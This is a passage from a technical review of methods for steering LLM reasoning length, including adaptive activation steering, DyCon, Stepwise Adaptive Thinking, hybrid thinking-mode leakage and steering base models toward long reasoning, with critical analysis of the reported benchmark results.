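The first high value triggers the brake, but it also enters the window and raises the threshold for the next eight tokens. The model returns to full speed after four more tokens, even though the passage is still 2.5 times as difficult as the earlier text by this measure. The rule therefore responds to jumps in the signal and can miss a long stretch of uniformly hard reasoning. Each brake steers only two tokens toward slow reasoning unless another follows.

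Some brakes would also occur by chance. If the estimates were independent draws from a normal distribution, about 5 or 6% of tokens would exceed the threshold at λ = 2 and about 10 or 11% at λ = 1.5.

### Adaptive against constant steering

Lin and colleagues tested the rule on four models with MATH-500, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond. On average, it raised accuracy by 1.26 percentage points and reduced token use by 8.56%. The table compares the rule with constant steering at the two ends of its range. Each entry shows the average change in accuracy from the unsteered model over the four tests, in percentage points, with the average change in token use in brackets.

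| Model | Constant, 4 toward fast | Constant, 4 toward slow | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −1.1 (−15%) | +1.4 (+22%) | +1.7 (−11%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | −4.6 (−28%) | +2.8 (+34%) | +0.7 (−13%) |
| QwQ-32B | +0.4 (−10%) | +2.2 (+10%) | +1.0 (−5%) |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.1 (−7%) | +1.3 (+7%) | +1.6 (−5%) |

Adaptive control is the only one of the three methods that both raised accuracy and shortened the output in every model. But constant steering toward slow reasoning was more accurate than adaptive control in 10 of the 16 combinations of model and test, and tied with it in one. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 69.2% without steering, 70.7% with adaptive control and 73.8% with constant slow steering. Constant slow steering is probably the better choice for a user who cares only about accuracy.

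Constant steering toward fast reasoning was occasionally the better choice. QwQ-32B scored 67.5% on AIME 2025 with constant steering and 67.4% with adaptive control, which used about 650 more tokens.

A straight line between the unsteered result and the result at strength 4 toward fast gives a rough estimate of how accurate constant steering would be at the same response length as the adaptive rule. The adaptive rule is more accurate than this estimate in all 16 cases, by 2.2 points on average, although two of the estimates require extending the line beyond strength 4. This is good evidence that adaptive control is a better way to save tokens than constant fast steering, at least on mathematics and science questions. Lin and colleagues didn't test the adaptive rule on programming.

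### How much the difficulty signal adds

An adaptive rule could work even if its difficulty estimate were useless, because steering toward fast reasoning most of the time, with occasional interruptions, might help on its own.

Lin and colleagues tested the signal in the 7-billion-parameter model by replacing it with a random choice. At each token, the program steered toward either fast or slow reasoning, always at strength 4.

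| Control | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.9% (3,404) | 52.5% (12,451) | 46.6% (6,189) |
| Coin flips | 93.4% (3,863) | 52.5% (14,505) | 47.5% (7,113) |
| Adaptive | 93.7% (3,123) | 53.8% (10,851) | 48.8% (5,422) |

The adaptive rule and the coin-flip control differ in accuracy by at most 1.3 points, which on AIME is 3 of 240 responses. They differ more in response length, but that may be because their average steering strengths differ. The coin flips average zero, whereas the adaptive rule stays at full speed between slowdowns. If 5% of tokens triggered a slowdown at random, the rule's average strength would be about 3 toward fast. A fairer control would slow down at random tokens, as often as the adaptive rule does, and then speed up in the same way.

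In the coin-flip test, equal amounts of fast and slow steering lengthened the responses by 13 to 16%, so the slow steps had the larger effect. A few slow tokens may be enough to start a check, which could explain why short periods of slow steering might matter. The check would then continue without more slow steering because the model's earlier output is part of its input.

The threshold λ has a large effect on the accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The model scored 70.7% on AIME 2024 at λ = 1.5, but 64.4% at λ = 2, the setting used for the smaller models. The lower score is below its unsteered score. For each DeepSeek model, the chosen λ gave the highest accuracy on both MATH-500 and AIME 2024, which also appear in the main comparison. If the researchers chose λ from these results, the reported gains are somewhat too high.

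Raising the adaptive rule's maximum speed gives mixed results. When the rule could steer toward fast thinking at a strength of up to 8, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 65.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 56.7% under constant steering at strength 8. The 7-billion-parameter model scored lower with the adaptive rule (48.3%) than with constant steering (53.3%), which also used about 1,600 fewer tokens.

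Lin and colleagues also give examples of what happens when the program slows the model at a particular point. In one AIME problem, Bob lists every set of positive integers whose largest element belongs to Alice's set. The model wrongly excluded the set that contains only the largest element. It corrected the mistake when the program slowed it after "Wait", but repeated the mistake when the program kept it at full speed. However, the researchers picked such examples by looking for turning points among the tokens with the strongest signals, and a single pair of continuations can differ by chance because the model samples its tokens.

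### DyCon: reading hidden states without editing them

In *DyCon*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate difficulty from the amount of reasoning remaining. They ran each model on 600 problems from the MATH training set and, at every blank line, recorded the hidden state and the number of tokens, *r*, left in the thinking block. They then trained a linear model to predict ln(1 + *r*), rescaled between 0 and 1, from the hidden state. The logarithm keeps a few extremely long responses from dominating the fit.

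The prediction serves as the difficulty estimate. The predictor is trained with ridge regression. Like Sheng and colleagues' Lasso regression, this penalises large weights, but it doesn't set any to zero. On held-out data, the predictions explained 64% of the variation for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 80% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507.

DyCon reads the hidden states but doesn't change them. It acts on the logits of 17 words and phrases that often accompany reflection, including "wait", "alternatively", "but" and "check". Let *m* be the amount by which such a word's logit exceeds the average over the whole vocabulary. If the estimated difficulty is below a fixed threshold, the program lowers the logit by

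(1 − difficulty) × *m*,

and if the difficulty is at or above the threshold, by

(1 − difficulty) × √*m*.

The method leaves below-average logits unchanged. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the logit of "wait" is 16 above average. At an estimated difficulty of 0.8, the logit falls by 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, which divides the odds of the word by 2.2. At a difficulty of 0.3, it falls by 0.7 × 16 = 11.2, which divides the odds by more than 70,000. The method therefore allows most reflection words on difficult steps but almost never allows them on easy ones.

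Like DyCon, Li and colleagues' budget guidance predicts the remaining length and adjusts token probabilities, but it does so to meet a budget, while DyCon has no target length. DyCon's predictor also takes much less training because it is only a linear regression on the model's own responses.

The table shows results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with average tokens in brackets. Tu and colleagues included two methods that don't estimate difficulty. NoWait, an earlier method, suppresses the same words throughout. The other is DyCon with its difficulty estimate replaced by a constant.

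| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 92.0% (3,955) | 50.0% (13,008) | 90.6% (1,214) |
| DyCon | 92.0% (3,216) | 53.3% (10,906) | 91.1% (880) |
| Lin and colleagues' steering | 90.0% (2,818) | 50.0% (12,588) | 86.4% (478) |
| Manifold Steering | 88.4% (2,239) | 53.3% (8,457) | 87.6% (440) |
| NoWait | 89.6% (2,702) | 40.0% (7,281) | 89.1% (794) |
| DyCon with a constant | 88.4% (2,735) | 33.3% (7,738) | 89.1% (798) |

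In this rerun, Lin and colleagues' method lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 2 points, whereas adaptive control raised it by 0.8 points in their own test. The rerun looks more like their result for constant steering toward fast reasoning at strength 4, which was 91.4% accuracy with 2,785 tokens. Tu and colleagues may therefore have run the constant version or used different settings. On GSM8K, the method lost 4.2 points, or about 55 problems, which is unlikely to be due to chance, but it used 61% fewer tokens. DyCon kept its accuracy while using 28% fewer tokens.

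The Manifold Steering row is misleading. Its MATH-500 and GSM8K numbers are identical to those in the original Manifold Steering paper, where the unsteered model scored 88.2% on MATH-500. The table's MATH-500 baseline is 92.0%, so a gain of 0.2 points looks like a loss of 3.6 points.

The last row shows that a constant can't simply replace the estimate, but that constant also shortened the responses much more than DyCon did. A weaker constant, tuned to match DyCon's average response length, would better test whether the timing matters. Tu and colleagues also tried estimating difficulty from the entropy of the next-token probabilities. This matched DyCon's 53.3% accuracy on AIME 2024 with 9% more tokens, but it saved only 3% of tokens on GSM8K, where DyCon saved 28%.

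Across four models and six mathematics tests, DyCon reduced token use by 4% to 41% and changed accuracy by −0.2 to +6.7 points. The largest accuracy gains are doubtful because each AIME result in this comparison comes from one response per problem. When the researchers repeated the test 30 times, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy gain on AIME 2024 fell from 3.3 points to 1.6, while its token saving rose to 24%. The standard deviation of accuracy between single runs was about 4 to 6 points.

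DyCon raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on GPQA Diamond from 38.4% to 47.0%, but this result has a similar problem. The unsteered score is well below the 46.6% that Lin and colleagues reported, so most of the gain may reflect an unlucky or faulty baseline. On LiveCodeBench, the model used 5% fewer tokens with DyCon, and its score fell by half a point.

Tu and colleagues also tested a version that makes reflection words more likely on difficult steps. It was more accurate but saved far fewer tokens. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 56.7% with 12,716 tokens, close to the number it used without control. Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 rose from 76.7% to 90.0% on AIME 2025, but it averaged 80.2% over 30 runs without control, so part of that gain is due to chance.

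### Instructions between steps, and a trained controller

The same two-part design works with other signals and actions. *SAT* (Stepwise Adaptive Thinking; Huang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) changes the model's speed by inserting short control tags into its reasoning. The four modes are slow, normal, fast and skip. Skip encourages the model to finish.

The difficulty estimate comes from a separate network with 30 million parameters. It takes in the text of each reasoning step, along with measures of the main model's uncertainty, and estimates the probability that the reasoning will lead to a correct answer. The difficulty is 1 minus this probability. The researchers trained the network to imitate a process reward model, a 7-billion-parameter model that scores individual reasoning steps. Training took less than five minutes on one GPU because they changed only about 150,000 of the network's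 parameters.

To avoid constant switching, the program moves from normal to fast only if all the recent difficulty scores are below 0.2, and from normal to slow only if all are above 0.6. If the scores remain very high in slow mode, it switches to skip. On average over nine models and five mathematics tests, token use fell by 25.1% and accuracy rose by 1.5 points. Attaching the small network barely slowed the model (29.98 tokens per second instead of 30.14), so the shorter responses took about 37% less time in the test that was timed.

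Part of the accuracy gain came from answers that would otherwise have hit the 16,384-token limit. In the Qwen3 models, these failures fell from 154 to 116. The gain would probably be smaller with a higher limit.

In an ablation on Qwen3-14B, the full method saved 36.9% of tokens on MATH-500, while a version without the fast mode still saved 29.9%. Most of the saving therefore didn't depend on recognising easy steps and speeding them up. On GSM8K, by contrast, the program chose fast mode for 98.9% of steps, so it amounted to a constant request for brevity.

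He and Tang (2025), in *Learning to Ponder*, steer hidden states directly, like Lin and colleagues, but train a small network to choose the strength. Their steering vector is the difference between hidden states after a prompt to think step by step and after a prompt to answer directly. Before each token, a controller with fewer than a million parameters reads the hidden state and either stops or adds the vector and reads the result again. Each addition is smaller than the last:

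added at step *k* = α₀ × e^(−β*k*) × vector, for *k* = 0, 1, 2, …

With α₀ = 1 and β = 0.5, the first three additions have strengths 1, 0.61 and 0.37, which sum to 1.97. The total stays below 2.55 however many steps follow. He and Tang call these "pondering" steps, but the steps add no text, so the controller in effect chooses one of several steering strengths for each token. It learned this through reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct and complete answers and penalties for computation and repetition.

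The experiments provide little evidence about reasoning models, because He and Tang tested ordinary chat models and limited responses to 500 tokens. With step-by-step prompting, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged exactly 500 tokens on MATH-500, so every response hit the limit. The controller cut the average to 422 tokens and raised accuracy from 51% to 54%, but the gain could be due to more answers being finished within the limit. Oddly, a vector toward step-by-step reasoning made responses shorter. The main comparison doesn't include the same vector at a constant strength, so it doesn't show what the controller adds.

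The paper's computation figures can't be right as they stand. On GSM8K, the same model used 32% fewer tokens, but the reported number of operations fell by a factor of about 30,000. The method still runs the full model for every token, so the two operation counts must measure different things.

| Method | Signal | Action | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Disagreement between early and last layers, at every token | Changes the steering strength | Extra vocabulary scores from about 7 to 11 layers |
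| Tu and colleagues | Predicted remaining length, at every blank line | Lowers the logits of reflection words | A regression on responses to 600 problems |
| Huang, Bai and colleagues | Estimated chance of a correct answer, at every step | Inserts control tags | A separate network with 30 million parameters |
| He and Tang | Output of a trained controller, at every token | Adds a steering vector zero or more times | Reinforcement learning of a small network |

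### Difficulty or the model's own habits?

Remaining length is somewhat related to difficulty. On MATH problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averaged 1,932 tokens at the easiest level and 5,580 at the hardest. Tu and colleagues also grouped responses by length and found that groups with longer responses were less accurate, with correlations mostly between −0.8 and −0.99. The direction is clear, although averaging within groups makes the correlations look stronger than they are for single questions.

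Remaining length is a flawed measure of difficulty because it includes the tokens a model generates after it has solved the problem. QwQ-32B-Preview generated another 862 tokens after it first found the sum of 2 and 3. On the scale that Tu and colleagues used for the later QwQ-32B, 862 remaining tokens correspond to a difficulty of 0.65. That model's average on GSM8K is 0.61, so the label would rate the already solved addition as harder than a typical word problem.

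DyCon suppresses reflection least when it predicts that a lot of reasoning remains. If a model habitually overthinks a certain kind of question, the predictor will learn to predict long reasoning for it, and DyCon will leave much of the excess in place. This excess is often large. Tu and colleagues used another model to find the first step containing the correct answer, and in half of QwQ-32B's responses it came within the first third of the steps.

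They compared predicted with "ground-truth" difficulty on several benchmarks and found close agreement. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 on MATH-500, both averaged 0.69. But the ground truth is the rescaled remaining length, so the agreement only shows that the predictor is good at predicting length. It was less accurate on MultiChallenge, a non-mathematical test of conversations with several turns, where it gave 0.64 when the true value was 0.48. Adding other subjects to the training data, including examples from MultiChallenge, removed the error.

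Tu and colleagues also argue that difficulty changes during a response, because their difficulty estimates usually fall as the response continues. But the number of remaining tokens falls by one with every token generated, so a predictor trained on it would show this trend even if the problem never became easier. A separate test provides better evidence. Four models rated their progress after each step on a three-point scale from almost solved to missing a key idea, and on the hardest MATH problems, the ratings moved toward "almost solved" on average. These ratings don't have to improve as the response continues, although a model might base them on how long it has been reasoning.

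One of their experiments shows that the labels depend partly on the model's habits. They used DyCon to generate shorter responses, retrained the predictor on these, and applied it to Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 again on the same problems. The new predictor reduced token use further on all three tests, including from 18,867 to 17,156 on AIME 2024, with equal or better accuracy. If the original labels had measured only the difficulty of the problems, shorter responses shouldn't have improved them. A third round raised the share of explained variation again, from 91% to 93%, but accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 80.0% to 73.3%, so better predictions of length don't guarantee better control.

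Predicting directly when the model has solved the problem was difficult. Tu and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to detect whether a step comes after the first correct answer, and it was right 92 to 95% of the time. But it mostly learned to recognise phrases such as "Final answer", and could stop the model at a wrong conclusion that the model would otherwise have corrected.

Disagreement between layers doesn't use length as a label, so it avoids this problem, but it may depend on which word is being predicted. Billa found that early layers often contain no sign of the correct next token under the logit lens. A high divergence could mean only that a word is hard to predict from early layers, whether or not the reasoning is difficult. Words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" might produce high values even when they introduce a pointless check. One could test this by comparing the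 signal for the same word before checks that find an error and before checks that don't.

Steering also affects this signal. In the DeepSeek models, Lin and colleagues steer layers after the ones from which they read the early predictions, so the intervention can change the last layer's prediction for a token without changing the early ones. A rise in divergence may therefore come partly from a change in steering strength, but the rule would respond as if the passage were harder.

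The estimate in Stepwise Adaptive Thinking is closer to what most people would call difficulty, because it is meant to predict success. Yet a low chance of success can mean either that the model needs to think more or that it cannot realistically solve the problem. The method uses its slow mode in the first case and its skip mode in the second, but it separates them only by how high the score is. On AIME 2025, it saved 24.3% of tokens on the questions that Qwen3-8B answered correctly but only 5.2% on those it got wrong. Ten of the 12 wrong responses ran to the token limit, so the method used the most computation on questions that the model never finished.

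## Switching extended thinking on and off

Adaptive control changes how a model reasons once it has started thinking. In a hybrid model, the user can also choose whether the model writes a thinking block at all. This switch works only partly in the open models that researchers have studied, which still work through hard problems at length in the visible answer when thinking is off. If a developer trains such a model further with thinking off and its accuracy rises, the gain may come from extra thinking rather than better direct answers. Steering can help distinguish between these explanations. Researchers have also steered models that never had a thinking mode, to test how much of long reasoning requires special training.

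### How the switch works

When a Qwen3 model is in thinking mode, the prompt ends where the model's turn begins, and the model generates the start-of-thinking token itself. To turn thinking off, the chat software appends an empty thinking block to the prompt: the start-of-thinking token, a blank line, the end-of-thinking token and another blank line. The model then continues as though it had already finished thinking. A user can also request either mode with a control tag in the message. The same weights produce both kinds of response, and training on examples of each teaches the model to distinguish the modes.

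*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) investigates how the empty block affects Qwen3 models. Later tokens can draw information from the block only through attention heads, and about 90% of the heads give it less than 1% of their attention. The researchers stopped some heads from attending to the block and measured how far the hidden states moved along the direction from their usual non-thinking position (0) to the thinking position (1).

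Blocking all heads moved Qwen3-8B to 1.11, slightly past its thinking position. Blocking only the 5% of heads that attend most to the block (about 58 of 1,152) moved it to 0.78, while blocking a random 5% moved it to 0.03. So those 58 or so heads carry most of the signal that keeps thinking off. This test measured the model's internal state as it processed existing responses, not what it would go on to write.

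### Reasoning in the visible answer

*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen3-8B, with thinking on and off, to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older chat model without a thinking mode. The table gives accuracy, with average token counts in brackets.

| Test | Qwen3-8B, thinking on | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | Older chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 92.8% (4,384) | 82.9% (958) | 59.9% (703) |
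| AIME 2024 | 63.3% (11,395) | 24.0% (4,062) | 6.7% (1,729) |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1% (7,451) | 47.9% (1,365) | 30.2% (775) |

With thinking off, Qwen3-8B wrote more than the chat model on every test, and more than twice as much on AIME. In rare cases, it wrote "Wait" partway through a response and rejected a result. Across all its MATH-500 responses, it used 646 reflection words, less than 1% of the 83,703 it used with thinking on.

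The researchers also had another language model classify responses from three Qwen3 models, and it found visible reasoning in 92 to 100% of those written with thinking off. This probably overstates the problem, because the paper's example prompt includes the instruction to "reason step by step", so the user requested a worked solution. The older chat model is also an imperfect baseline, because it differs from Qwen3-8B in many ways besides lacking a thinking mode.

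In a more controlled comparison from the same study, Wang and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B on 80,000 examples each. They trained one copy only on long thinking, one only on direct solutions, and one on a mixture. On MATH-500 with thinking off, the mixed copy scored 77.4% with 2,971 tokens, while the direct-only copy scored 53.1% with 430 tokens. The mixed copy used 64,622 reflection words, and the direct-only copy used none. Training on thinking examples had therefore changed how the model responded with thinking off. The effect depended on the questions, though. On AIME 2024 with thinking off, the mixed copy averaged 854 tokens and used one reflection word across all its responses.

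Several changes to the training shortened the non-thinking responses. They included using more examples, raising the share of direct solutions, and training the model to think first, then introducing the mixture. With thinking off, the final recipe cut MATH-500 responses from 1,086 tokens to 586 while accuracy stayed at about 63%. But on MMLU-STEM, the science and mathematics part of MMLU, accuracy fell from 81.0% to 60.6% as responses shrank from 2,014 tokens to 957, apparently because the unwanted reasoning had been helping the model there.

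*Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, April 2026) reported even longer responses. With thinking off, Qwen3-4B averaged 12,506 tokens on AIME 2024, about three-quarters of the 16,466 it used with thinking on. But it solved only 23.3% of the problems instead of 68.0%, and used 0.17 reflection words per response instead of 98. Counting words such as "wait" would have missed almost all of this extra text. The 2025 study measured 4,636 tokens for the same model, mode and test, so the length depends heavily on the setup. A higher limit on response length could explain much of the difference if some responses repeat themselves until they reach it.

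The 2026 study also tested a way to separate the modes inside the network. Besides attention heads, each layer contains an MLP, which processes each token separately. Path-Lock Expert keeps the attention heads shared but gives every layer two MLPs, one for each mode, and the control tag determines which one the model uses for the whole response. On AIME 2024 with thinking off, this version of Qwen3-4B averaged 4,101 tokens and scored 44.7%, while the 2025 recipe gave 8,665 tokens and 35.3%. Sharing the MLPs therefore seems to cause some of the leakage, although 4,101 tokens is still long for a direct answer. A similar comparison with Qwen2.5-7B is less informative because the baseline's MATH-500 result is identical to one in the 2025 study, which used different training data.

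### Separating better answers from more thinking

Suppose a developer trains a hybrid model on mathematics with thinking off, and its accuracy in that mode rises from 20% to 40%. The model may have become better at answering directly, or it may now do more of what it previously did with thinking on. *Thinking Leakage* (Liu and Honavar, 2026) is named after the second possibility and estimates its size by steering models toward and away from thinking.

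Their vector is the difference in mean activations, at one layer, between text the original model generated with thinking on and text it generated with thinking off. They measured how far the further training moved the non-thinking average along this vector. A shift of 1 would move that average to the original thinking average.

Say that the training produced a shift of 0.6. The audit needs four accuracies, all measured with thinking off:

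| Weights | At the original position | Shifted by 0.6 toward thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20% | 31% |
| Further-trained model | 28% | 40% |

The 20% and 40% come from ordinary tests. The 31% comes from adding 0.6 times the vector to the original model's hidden states at every generated token. The 28% comes from subtracting the same amount from the further-trained model's hidden states, which on average returns them to the original model's position.

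Training raised accuracy by 20 points, and undoing the shift removes 12 of them, so the leakage ratio is 12/20, or 60%. Applying the same shift to the original model raises its accuracy by 11 points, which gives a second estimate of the shift's contribution. The two estimates agree if the shift has the same effect on accuracy with either set of weights.

### What the audit found

Liu and Honavar further trained Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and MiniCPM4.1-8B with thinking off, using reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning or self-distillation. They tested the models on 120 problems from four recent mathematics competitions.

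Successful training moved the models toward thinking mode. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B's average non-thinking state had moved by 66% of the original distance between the modes, and its thinking state by only 10%. As a control, the researchers built a second direction from the solution that a model writes after its thinking block. Training caused almost no shift along this direction, and steering along it produced no comparable gain. Because that solution comes late in a long response, these results suggest that the main vector probably captures more than position in the text.

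At the best strength, steering the original models toward thinking produced 92 to 110% of the accuracy gain from the best further training and closed about 70% of the gap to thinking mode. However, the best strength was 1.5 for MiniCPM4.1-8B and 2 for the Qwen models, well above the shift of at most 0.66 that reinforcement learning had produced in Qwen3-8B. The steering gains therefore don't measure how much of the training gain leakage caused.

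Steering the further-trained models back is a better measure of how much of the accuracy gain comes from the shift toward thinking. In nine checkpoints that had improved and shifted toward thinking, undoing the shift removed 42 to 79% of the gain, with an average of 54.5%. The share removed was about 50% for reinforcement learning and 60% for supervised fine-tuning, and it was highest for a self-distilled version of Qwen3-8B.

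The estimates from the original models were similar. For Qwen3-8B, a shift of 0.6 would account for about 10 points of accuracy in the further-trained versions, and adding the same shift to the original model would raise its accuracy by about 9 points. The two estimates differed more for Qwen3-4B, at 11 and 8 points.

Damage to the text probably explains little of the drop in accuracy from subtracting a vector. The models did repeat themselves more often, but 91% of the drop remained when Liu and Honavar counted only responses that ended normally. Subtracting random vectors had almost no effect. Two versions had also moved away from thinking during training and become less accurate. Adding the vector to undo this shift raised their accuracy.

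The rest of the gain is harder to interpret. Liu and Honavar point out that a single vector may miss some forms of thinking, in which case the true share is higher. The vector could also contain something that helps with direct answers, which would make the true share lower. The 42 to 79% range covers only versions that improved while moving toward thinking, so it isn't an average over all training runs.

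Steering can also push a further-trained model beyond the shift it learned in training. At a steering strength of 1, Qwen3-8B's accuracy with thinking off rose from 47.2% to 55.3%, within half a point of the original model's accuracy with thinking on. A user can get that accuracy by turning thinking on, so the method is more useful for auditing a model than for running one.

### Reinforcement learning with thinking off

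Zhu and colleagues tested the same idea with different interventions. They trained three Qwen3 models by reinforcement learning with thinking off and evaluated them on 90 AIME problems. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 17% to 43%. Its average response grew from 2,700 tokens to 7,200, and the average number of reflection words per response rose from 1.3 to 13. The original model scored 74% with thinking on.

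One experiment exaggerated what training had done to the weights. If *W*₀ stands for the original weights and Δ*W* for the change, the trained model has weights *W*₀ + Δ*W*. The researchers built models with weights

*W*₀ + *c* × Δ*W*, for *c* greater than 1.

With thinking off, the prompt has already closed the thinking block, so the model does not need to generate another end-of-thinking token. The original model never did so in 1,260 responses. At *c* = 3, the token appeared in 51% of responses, typically 91% of the way through, compared with 92% in thinking mode. This is unusually direct evidence of leakage, because the reward did not encourage the model to produce that token. Accuracy rose to as much as 72% but never passed the original thinking mode's 74%, even though the researchers tried different values of *c* on the same problems.

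In another experiment, the original and the trained Qwen3-8B processed the same text in parallel while a program copied part of one model's hidden states into the other, at every token and in every layer except the last. The copied part was only the component along eight directions that separate the two modes.

| Model that generates the response | Copied component | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 18.9% |
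| Trained | None | 41.1% |
| Trained | From the original model | 24.4% |
| Original | From the trained model | 30.0% |

Copying the original model's component into the trained model removed 75% of the gain, and copying the trained model's component into the original model transferred 50% of it. Doing the same with the eight directions along which the hidden states varied most removed 22% and transferred 25%. Random directions had little effect.

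Copying just the main thinking direction removed 22% of the gain, the same as this control and much less than the roughly 50% that Liu and Honavar report for reinforcement learning. The two directions come from different comparisons. Liu and Honavar averaged over different texts, one set written with thinking on and the other with thinking off, so their vector includes writing style. Zhu and colleagues ran the same text after both kinds of prompt, which isolates the effect of the prompt. Chance may also contribute to the gap, since each accuracy is based on 180 responses and 22% of the gain is about nine of them. Both studies suggest that thinking accounts for much of the improvement, but they don't establish that it lies along a single direction.

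The researchers replaced the output of one attention head in the original Qwen3-8B with the output of the same head in the trained model. This change alone produced 44% of the shift toward thinking. The head is among the 0.2% that attend most to the empty thinking block. Training seems to have weakened the signal that keeps thinking off.

Training pushes the model toward thinking even though the reward depends only on the final answer. The algorithm compares several responses to the same question, making the correct ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Zhu and colleagues scored how closely each response resembled the original model's thinking. Correct responses ranked an average of 3 percentile points higher than wrong ones to the same question. This difference is small, but training applies it repeatedly. A single update computed from these comparisons moved the model slightly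 toward thinking, while an update computed after shuffling the rewards and penalties among the responses to each question moved it slightly away.

### Adding reasoning to base models

The models in these audits could already think at length before the further training began. To find out where that ability comes from, researchers have to start with base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to reason at length.

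*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, in its revised 2026 version, steers a base model with help from a reasoning model that developers trained from it. The two models process the same text, and each token takes up to three steps:

1. Both models predict the next token. If they agree, the program writes that token.
2. If they disagree, a small sparse autoencoder reads the reasoning model's hidden state and assigns it to one of 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.
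3. The program adds the vector for that category to the base model's hidden state, and the base model chooses the token. A small network sets the steering strength.

The researchers optimised each vector to make the base model more likely to produce the reasoning model's next token at points where the two models disagreed.

The table shows some of the MATH-500 results. The share recovered is the fraction of the gap between the base and reasoning models that steering closes. Open-Reasoner-Zero models learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, DeepSeek's distilled models by imitating R1's responses, and QwQ-32B by imitation followed by reinforcement learning.

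| Base model | Reasoning model | Base | Steered | Reasoning | Share recovered | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% | 23.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% | 22.7% |
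| Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1% | 12.5% |

Across three mathematics tests, steering recovered an average of about 76% of the gap for the four models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% for the four distilled models. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation also teaches new ones. The larger distilled models recovered more than the smaller ones, perhaps because larger base models already have more of the relevant abilities.

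Some of the accuracies look doubtful. The distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model scores 93.4% on MATH-500 here, with a limit of 2,048 tokens, but Sun, Yan and Weng measured 82.2% for it in *ThinkEdit*. An inflated score would exaggerate the gap and make the recovered share too small. But even with the 82.2% figure, the share would be only about 10%, so an inflated score doesn't explain the difference between the two kinds of training.

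The base models' scores raise the opposite concern. Without steering, Qwen2.5-32B solved 69.5% of GSM8K problems, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B solved 71.5%. The larger model may have failed for reasons unrelated to reasoning, such as not giving a clear final answer. If so, part of the gap that steering recovered could come from fixing those failures.

### How much help does the reasoning model give?

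One objection to this experiment is that the base model doesn't reason on its own, because the reasoning model helps determine at every token whether to steer and with which vector. The researchers also trained the vectors, and the network that sets their strength, to match the reasoning model's predictions.

The paper overstates its case in replying that so few interventions, drawn from a handful of vectors, can't carry enough information to dictate correct answers. If a response has 500 tokens and the program steers 6% of them, choosing among 15 vectors each time, those 30 choices can carry up to 30 × log₂(15), or about 117 bits. A whole number from 0 to 999 takes only 10 bits. The reasoning model could in principle pass on an answer this way, although vectors for general habits such as checking would be a clumsy way to do it.

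Tests that removed one component at a time are more informative. The researchers ran them on the 1.5- and 32-billion-parameter models trained by reinforcement learning, where the full method recovered about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH-500.

| Change | Recovered, 1.5B and 32B models |
|---|---|
| Random category at the right moments | 20 to 28% |
| Random vectors of the same length | −28% and −13% |
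| Right vectors at random moments | −8% and 28% |

The negative values mean that steering made the base model worse. The vectors have to point in the right directions, which supports the claim that the base model contains something useful they can activate. They also have to be applied at the right time, which the reasoning model determines. The experiment therefore doesn't provide a lower-compute substitute for a reasoning model, since the reasoning model has to run alongside the base model throughout.

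### Amplifying a few activations

A method that sets its own timing would avoid this objection. In *Activation Control for Efficiently Eliciting Long Chain-of-thought Ability of Language Models*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a simple rule instead of a reasoning model. Whenever a sentence contains at least five digits, the program inserts "Wait" at the start of the next sentence, then skips the following four.

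After each "Wait", the program also amplifies 150 activations, which are single numbers inside the MLPs. The researchers chose them by comparing long, correct responses that contained self-checks with short, incorrect ones that contained none. More than half of the activations that differed strongly were in the last layer. In reasoning models, the most important of these activations rises sharply after "Wait" and then fades, so the program imitates this pattern:

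new activation = old activation × (1 + 4*f*(*t*)), where *f*(*t*) = 0.17 − 0.033 × ln(*t* − 0.997)

and *t* is the distance from "Wait" in tokens. With these values, which the researchers fitted to Qwen2.5-7B, the program multiplies the activations by about 2.4 at the first token, 1.4 at the tenth and 1.07 at the hundredth.

The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy, with average tokens in brackets. AMC 2023 is a high-school mathematics contest.

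| Method | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.2% (328) | 45.0% (436) | 30.3% (457) |
| "Wait" only | 66.0% (377) | 40.0% (613) | 33.3% (598) |
| Constant amplification only | 69.2% (329) | 45.0% (488) | 33.3% (467) |
| "Wait" with constant amplification | 66.4% (385) | 47.5% (584) | 31.3% (598) |
| "Wait" with fading amplification | 72.0% (369) | 57.5% (444) | 35.9% (586) |

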